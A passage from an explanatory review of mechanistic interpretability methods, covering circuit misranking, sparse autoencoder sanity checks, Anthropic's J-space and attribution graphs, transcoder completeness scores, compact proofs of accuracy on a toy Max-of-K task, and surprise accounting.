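They attribute misranking to context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's heads, so a circuit can score well because it copes with the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals from outside each circuit. In 96 pairs, some choice of signals reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough.

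The 96% is the share of pairs for which at least one of up to 50 attempted restorations worked, not the success rate of a typical restoration. Geng and colleagues also used resample ablation to decide which circuit was better, and their own results suggest that resampling distorts the context too. Some pairs they counted as misranked may therefore have been ranked correctly. The InterpBench result is less vulnerable to this problem because researchers know which mechanism those models contain.

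### High reconstruction scores with the wrong features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same question, since a dictionary could reconstruct activations well without finding the features that the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this on artificial activations with known features. Each activation has 100 dimensions and combines about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The researchers set the SAEs to match, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

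In the simpler version, every feature is equally common. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of these recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which always uses the same number of latents, recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, some features are far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only the 7–9% mentioned earlier.

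Researchers can't count the true features in a real language model, so the study compares ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps each latent's random starting output direction and learns only when to use it. A frozen-encoder SAE fixes at random the pattern each latent responds to and learns the latent's output direction. A soft-frozen SAE can change its output directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

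| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained (JumpReLU design) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK design) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. On a test of how well a written description of a latent predicts its activity, soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.88 and fully trained ones 0.90. On detecting a topic or sentiment with a single latent, even a frozen-decoder SAE matched a fully trained one, with both scoring 0.70.

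The soft-frozen results are less damning than they look, because training can still change the directions a lot. A unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction usually has a cosine close to 0 with any given feature, and training can raise that to about 0.6.

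The frozen decoder is a stricter comparison, and it scored much worse on reconstruction and editing, so those scores do depend on whether an SAE has learned its directions. The single-latent detection score didn't, perhaps because some of the more than 70,000 latents will match a concept by chance. The study describes itself as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs, and its results support that modest conclusion.

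### A small component with a large effect

In the opposite mismatch, a component accounts for little of a model's activity but controls an important part of its behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports such a component, called the J-space, in Anthropic's Claude models.

They began by asking which directions in a model's activations make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. A small push to the activations at layer ℓ changes the final layer's state, and the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes how. They averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

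J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h is the residual stream. Combining this matrix with the one that turns the final state into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging matters because a push might lead to "lightning" in one passage for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. The J-space consists of every sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

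To measure the J-space's share of a concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the result with 16 of the word directions. This J-space part accounts for only 6–7% of the variance, and is the small component mentioned earlier in connection with SAE errors.

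They then asked the model to think of a member of a category and name it. When the category was sports, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered, and replacing it with the direction for "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". Across many such swaps, swapping the pure word directions put the new answer among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. Swapping only the J-space part of each concept did so in 59% of trials, and swapping only the remaining part did so in 5%. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also prevented the remaining part from changing the relevant J-space values in later layers.

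The researchers rescaled every change to the same magnitude, so the experiment compares the directions of the two parts, not their effects at their natural sizes. At its natural size, a part with 6–7% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The experiment therefore shows that the J-space part is much more effective for its size, but not that it has 12 times the effect of the remainder in ordinary use. However, in a related experiment that added a concept to the model's activations instead of swapping one, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength.

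It is also unsurprising that directions chosen for their effect on words affect which word the model outputs, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. What else the directions do is more interesting. In one test, the researchers gave the model the same passage with different questions. When they asked it to name the part of speech of the next word, "adjective" appeared among the active J-space words while it read the passage. When they asked it to predict the next word, "adjective" didn't appear, but the model still predicted an adjective. It must therefore have used information about grammar that wasn't in the J-space.

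Anthropic likewise reports that Claude could speak fluently and recall simple facts without its J-space, but lost more complex reasoning. The J-space therefore matters a great deal for some behaviours and little for others, though it accounts for only 6–7% of the variance in activations. We can't tell a component like this from one that does nothing by its low share of variance alone.

The evidence comes from proprietary models, and Anthropic published the study itself. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is an outside commentary, but the report was still changing while they examined it, partly in response to their questions. The method is available for open models, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one. The example shows that other people can use the method, but it doesn't test the contrast between 59% and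 5%. To test that, an independent team would need to repeat the swaps on an open model, including the rescaling and the block on later layers.

### Tests that can tell explanations apart

A high coverage score is evidence only that the proposed parts can produce outputs similar to the full network's, on average, under one kind of ablation. A low score shows that the explanation leaves out something the metric measures. To find out whether an explanation is correct, researchers need tests that would give different results under competing explanations.

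| Rival to rule out | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel circuit does the same job | Remove the same parts from the circuit and the model | Whether the other circuit was active before the damage |
| The circuit does the task but not as the model does it | Compare answers on the model's errors, with matched margins | Whether the circuit makes those errors for the same reasons |
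| The score depends on how the circuit copes with ablation | Score it again with other replacements, or with some signals restored | Which result to trust if they disagree |
| Any large dictionary would score as well | Compare with an SAE whose directions are random and fixed | Whether the trained latents match the model's own features |
| The component has no effect of its own | Swap it and the remainder separately, with changes of equal size | Its effect on behaviours that the swap doesn't measure |

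Shi and colleagues accept the strongest claims about a feature only after an intervention on it has produced a measured change in behaviour. The most convincing interventions test a prediction that follows from the explanation but not from competing explanations.

Wang and colleagues predicted, for example, that if GPT-2 Small finds the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the recipient's name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives someone milk, so that both names occurred twice. The model then rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. They accept that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.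 But the result supports their claim that the model relies on detecting repeats, and it would still support that claim if the circuit recovered 20% of the model's margin instead of 87%.

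## Whether coverage can rise while the explanation stays understandable

It isn't obvious how much of a network's behavior an explanation can cover before it becomes as hard to follow as the network itself. Useful explanations lie between two extremes: a complete list of the network's weights, which accounts for everything the network does but which nobody can understand it by reading, and a one-line description such as "it predicts the next word", which is easy to understand but accounts for almost nothing. Most of the evidence about how much they can cover comes from attempts to build a more readable copy of a language model and to prove how well a tiny network performs.

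### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic's attribution graphs are the most developed attempt to build a copy of a network that people can understand. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate an MLP's computation by predicting its output from its input, instead of reconstructing activations.

The replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

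a(ℓ) = f(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the values of that layer's latents, E and D are learned matrices, and f sets values below a threshold to zero.

To explain the model's answer to one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of activations at their values on that prompt, and add error nodes for whatever the transcoder missed. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.

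The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two paths that combine to give 95. On one path, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for that combination, which favours sums ending in 5. The other path estimates the size of the sum, at roughly 92. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong ones digit.

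### Completeness and replacement scores

Anthropic scores its graphs by the share of influence on the output that comes from latents rather than error nodes. To calculate this, the researchers divide the absolute size of each arrow by the total for all arrows entering the same node, so that the shares entering each node add up to 1.

The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph's nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output more. (It is unrelated to the completeness criterion that Wang and colleagues applied to the names circuit.) The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes.

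High replacement is harder to achieve than high completeness because losses compound along a path. Suppose the output depends on latent B, which depends on latent A, which depends on an input token. If the output, B and A each receive 80% of their input from the node before them and 20% from errors, completeness is 0.80 and replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51.

*Circuit Tracing* compares the cross-layer design with per-layer transcoders, whose latents contribute only to their own layer. Both have 10 million latents and explain the same 18-layer research model. The last column below shows the completeness score raised to the power of the average path length, as in the example above.

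| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Average path length | Replacement | Replacement expected from the other two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The expected values are surprisingly close to the reported ones. *Circuit Tracing* lists the path lengths and the scores beside different example prompts, so some of the agreement may be luck. But the two designs have almost the same completeness, and shorter paths are enough to explain why one has a much higher replacement score.

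Shorter paths make a graph easier to read but may also make it less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph collapses into latents in the first layer. This simplification helps if the model is only strengthening the same signal. However, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the model does use this reinforcement, part of the rise from 0.37 to 0.61 comes from describing a shorter computation than the one the model performs.

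### Why 0.61 is not a share of the loss

Error nodes make a graph's sums exact, so loss recovered would be 100% for every graph on its own prompt, whatever its replacement score. The scores are shares of influence within the graph and don't use an ablated baseline.

The scores also ignore the sign of each contribution. If a latent contributes +5 to a node and an error contributes −4, the latent gets 5/9 of the credit, or 56%, although the node's total input is only 1. Because the attention patterns are fixed in advance, failing to explain them doesn't lower a graph's scores.

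That omission can be serious. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should continue with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the whole induction mechanism. Older methods did explain this. A graph could have few error nodes here and still omit the only interesting step.

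Running the replacement model without error nodes is a test closer to loss. Anthropic did this on tokens the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original in 50% of cases. It missed only about 11.5% of each MLP's output on average, but an error at one layer changes the input to every later layer.

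*DifFRACT* (2026) found a similar pattern when it replaced all 32 MLPs in FLUX.1 schnell, an image-generating model, with transcoders and added no error corrections. Over 512 prompts, the new images kept the composition, object placement and general style of the originals, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Whether such a replacement is good enough depends on whether the goal is to explain the overall image or its details.

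### How much people get from the graphs

Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the cases they published come from those successes. The estimate is a judgement about their own understanding, and it can't be combined with the other scores. For example, multiplying it by a replacement score of 0.61 gives about 15%, but that figure has no meaning.

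Size is one obstacle, because a full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Researchers therefore prune it to the most influential nodes and count the removed ones as errors. *Circuit Tracing* shows the effect of pruning on a prompt that asks for an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Expanding the graph from 27 to 55 nodes adds 12 points of completeness, while expanding it from 137 to 236 adds only 4. The early nodes are clearly worth reading, but reaching 0.95 completeness this way would probably mean reading a great many more.

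The usual remedy is to group similar latents and give each group one label. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automate this because an experienced researcher may need about two hours to read one graph by hand. They measure each latent's activation on several short prompts about related concepts, then group latents by the words that activate them.

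The method was tested on Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The program put 458 of the graph's 1,182 latents into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". An earlier human annotation of the same graph had put 21 latents into five groups.

| Explanation | Latents used | Completeness | Replacement | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated groups | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 40 of 49 |
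| Human groups | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 of 49 |

In each swap, they suppressed the latents for another state and strengthened those for Texas, then checked whether the model changed its answer to Austin. Swaps using random latents never succeeded, and swaps using the most influential latents, regardless of their labels, succeeded at most 6 times. The human groups did almost as well as the automated ones, despite a far lower replacement score. The comparison slightly favors the human groups, because the latents for the other 49 states always came from the automated method.

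Grouping therefore lets coverage rise without adding many labels, and eight labels are not much harder to follow than five. But a label such as "Texas" now stands for many latents that may do different things, and the swap tests only their combined effect. The method also worked less well elsewhere. Its success rate was 72.8% across all pairs of states, and only 18.9% for naming a painting's artist.

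*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives another reason not to judge a graph's parts by their share of influence. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. The latents for the planned word carried only a small share of the graph's total influence, probably because most of that influence concerns the need for some article, whether "a" or "an". But setting those latents to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped models that had been choosing the wrong article.

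### Trying to raise the scores

Higher scores are possible on small open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama transcoder has about a million latents and took 17 hours to train on one machine with eight GPUs.

These numbers don't show that the newer transcoders are better than Anthropic's. The newer ones seem to reconstruct MLP outputs less accurately. They explain 70–80% of the variance, while the error on Anthropic's 18-layer model was 11.5%. The difference in graph scores may come from the models, the prompts or how the researchers built the graphs.

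Transcoder training minimises reconstruction error in the hope that the replacement score will also improve. Draye and colleagues tried optimising replacement directly and found the results unstable and noisy. They suggest that the field needs a more robust objective, but don't explain what went wrong. Their result is weak evidence for a deeper limit on coverage, since a better training method might succeed.

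Making the dictionary larger has increased coverage, with diminishing returns, but *Circuit Tracing* reports that latents also became more specific as the transcoder grew. In one set of twelve prompts, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single latent was active on every prompt. A smaller transcoder would have broader latents, which are often easier to use in an explanation, but it would capture less of the computation.

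A larger dictionary can account for more of a network's ordinary activity without better predicting how the network responds to interventions. Anthropic changed some latents in both the original model and its error-corrected copy and compared the effects. After one layer, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged over subsequent layers, and the largest dictionaries did slightly worse.

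### Turning an explanation into a proof

The scores above are averages over ordinary inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and ask how short the proof can be.

The task, called Max-of-K, is very simple. A network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each network has one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 parameters. The 151 networks trained on this task had an average accuracy of 99.92% over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

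The mechanism is easy to state. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight, before normalization, by about 3.4. If the largest number is one more than each of the other three, it should get about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. If it is two more, its share should rise to about 79%.

Anyone can prove the accuracy of such a network, without understanding how it works, by running it on every input. This becomes impossible for larger networks because the number of inputs grows so quickly. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that many inputs need no separate check.

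Gross and colleagues' "cubic" proof separates the network into the part that determines where to attend, the part that copies, and a direct path from input to output. It then checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assumes the least favourable order. Their "sub-cubic" proofs use more of the explanation, so the computation they require grows with the square of the vocabulary size instead of its cube.

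| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,384 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,192 |

The last column shows how many numbers the proof has to treat as arbitrary. A proof that tries every input treats the network as an unexplained table with 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about 1.1 billion entries.

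The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than one that tries every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. For this network, a moderately compact account can guarantee almost all of the accuracy, but a very compact one can't.

Proof length and accuracy together give a way to grade understanding. A shorter proof involves less checking, so it has to rely more on the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation tends to give a higher guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the approach is promising because it accounts for many of the virtues they look for in an explanation.

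### Why small errors ruin short proofs

The guarantee falls to 70.2% even though the explanation of Max-of-K seems to be correct. In the attention calculation, the pattern "attend more to larger numbers" is about 620 times as strong as the next-strongest pattern. The network also has a term that makes attention depend on a number's position in the list. Setting that term to zero left average accuracy unchanged at 99.93%, so by this ordinary ablation test, the explanation can ignore position without any loss of accuracy.

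A proof has to account for a term even if that term usually does no harm. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as "pessimal ablation", which, unlike mean or resample ablation, gives all the unexplained parts the values that would most reduce the network's performance.

Suppose 100 unexplained parts each change a score by 0.1, up or down. The total change is typically about 1 if the signs are independent, because most of the changes cancel, but it is 10 if all the signs are unfavourable. A network whose correct answer leads by 5 will almost always be right in practice, but proving this requires knowing something about how the errors combine. Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless" and identify their accumulation as a key obstacle to compact proofs. The worst case grows quickly with the number of components, so the problem should be much worse in a network with many layers.

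A low guarantee can also result from a clumsy proof. Omitting a technical step called "mean+diff" from the sub-cubic proof lowers the guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the network and its mechanism are the same. A guarantee of 70.2% therefore doesn't mean the explanation is 70.2% correct or complete.

Compact proofs have still helped researchers choose between explanations. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied them to the algorithmic task for which two teams had proposed conflicting mechanisms. Their fuller account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, with a proof about three times faster than trying every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is a good result for the method, but the threefold speedup was on a network with one hidden layer, and a proof about a language model would be much harder.

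### Counting the cost of the explanation

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a less pessimistic way to balance coverage against length. It calls this surprise accounting:

total surprise = bits needed to state the explanation + surprise that remains once you have it

Researchers can treat the unexplained errors as random until someone finds a pattern in them, so they don't have to assume that small errors add up in the worst possible way. A simplified calculation shows how an incomplete explanation can have the better total. Suppose a network has 8,000 weights of 16 bits each, and its behaviour on some set of inputs carries 200,000 bits of surprise for someone with no explanation.

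| Invented example | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total | Surprise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0% |
| One-sentence rule | 200 | 150,000 | 150,200 | 25% |
| Detailed account | 10,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 70% |
| All the weights | 128,000 | 0 | 128,000 | 100% |

The list of weights has the highest coverage, but the detailed account has the lowest total, because covering the last 30% takes another 118,000 bits and removes only 60,000 bits of surprise. If researchers later found a pattern in the remaining errors that took 20,000 bits to describe, it would be worth adding.

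The Alignment Research Center has since tried to explain some extremely small networks in full, and has found it difficult. One family of recurrent networks reads a list one number at a time and finds the position of the second-largest number. The version for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters, and researchers can work out what it does. A version for lists of ten numbers has 432 parameters, and in 2026 the organisation still presented it as an open challenge. That network is about a twentieth of the size of the Max-of-K ones, so size can't be the only thing that makes networks hard to explain.

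### Making the network easier to explain

Researchers can also change how the network is trained. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss, and people could follow some of them connection by connection.

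A weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability, and OpenAI had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits also cover narrow tasks, and a complete account of one task doesn't show how much of the model's total loss can be explained. Still, the results show that the size of a circuit depends partly on how the network is trained, so a tangled circuit in an ordinary model may not mean the task is complex.

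Shi and colleagues describe parameter decomposition as splitting the weights themselves into components. It leaves the trained network unchanged. The methods published in 2025 look for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. The full set of components leaves nothing out, which avoids one problem with transcoders. But an explanation of a particular answer uses only some of the components, so researchers still have to test whether the network behaves the same without the others. The 2025 demonstrations used toy networks whose mechanisms were mostly known in advance. They are evidence that the method can recover a mechanism, but not that it would produce a readable account of a large model.

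### Missing tools or a messy remainder?

Some of the missing coverage is due to missing tools. Attribution graphs don't explain attention patterns, which *Circuit Tracing* describes as one of the most important problems to solve. Better methods have also improved on earlier explanations, so those explanations had not reached a limit. A better-designed transcoder raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61 with the same number of latents, even if some of the gain came from simplifying the computation. One technical step greatly improved the proof for Max-of-K.

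The case for a limit is stronger near full coverage. In the acronym graph, the number of nodes rises much faster than completeness. Anthropic's study of addition suggests this may be because Haiku combines many approximate rules, such as "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum is around 92", and almost no latent represents the full answer until the last few layers. An accurate explanation has to list these rules, and there may be no single procedure that summarises them.

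In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates the full model's output. They find that a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct the head of the distribution, meaning the tokens with the highest probabilities. That subgraph isn't necessarily understandable, since even a small part of a language model can contain a lot of unexplained computation. But the result suggests that explaining the top few predictions is easier than explaining every probability.

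Part of what an explanation leaves out is probably impossible to compress. Vaintrob's argument about precision implies that a trained network contains traces of chance events in its training, and no one can describe truly random numbers in fewer bits than they contain. Nobody knows how much of an ordinary language model consists of such traces. The 432-parameter network shows that part of a network can be hard to explain even when the whole network is small enough to inspect, but failing to find a short explanation doesn't prove that none exists.

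On this evidence, better tools should be able to raise coverage well above its present level for many behaviours, but a short and nearly complete explanation looks unlikely for networks trained in the usual way. A fairer test than comparing the highest coverage scores would fix the explanation at a size a person can read, perhaps 50 labelled parts, and measure whether new methods improve coverage on the same model and prompts. Each part would also need to pass its own intervention test, because otherwise researchers could raise the score just by putting more latents under each label.
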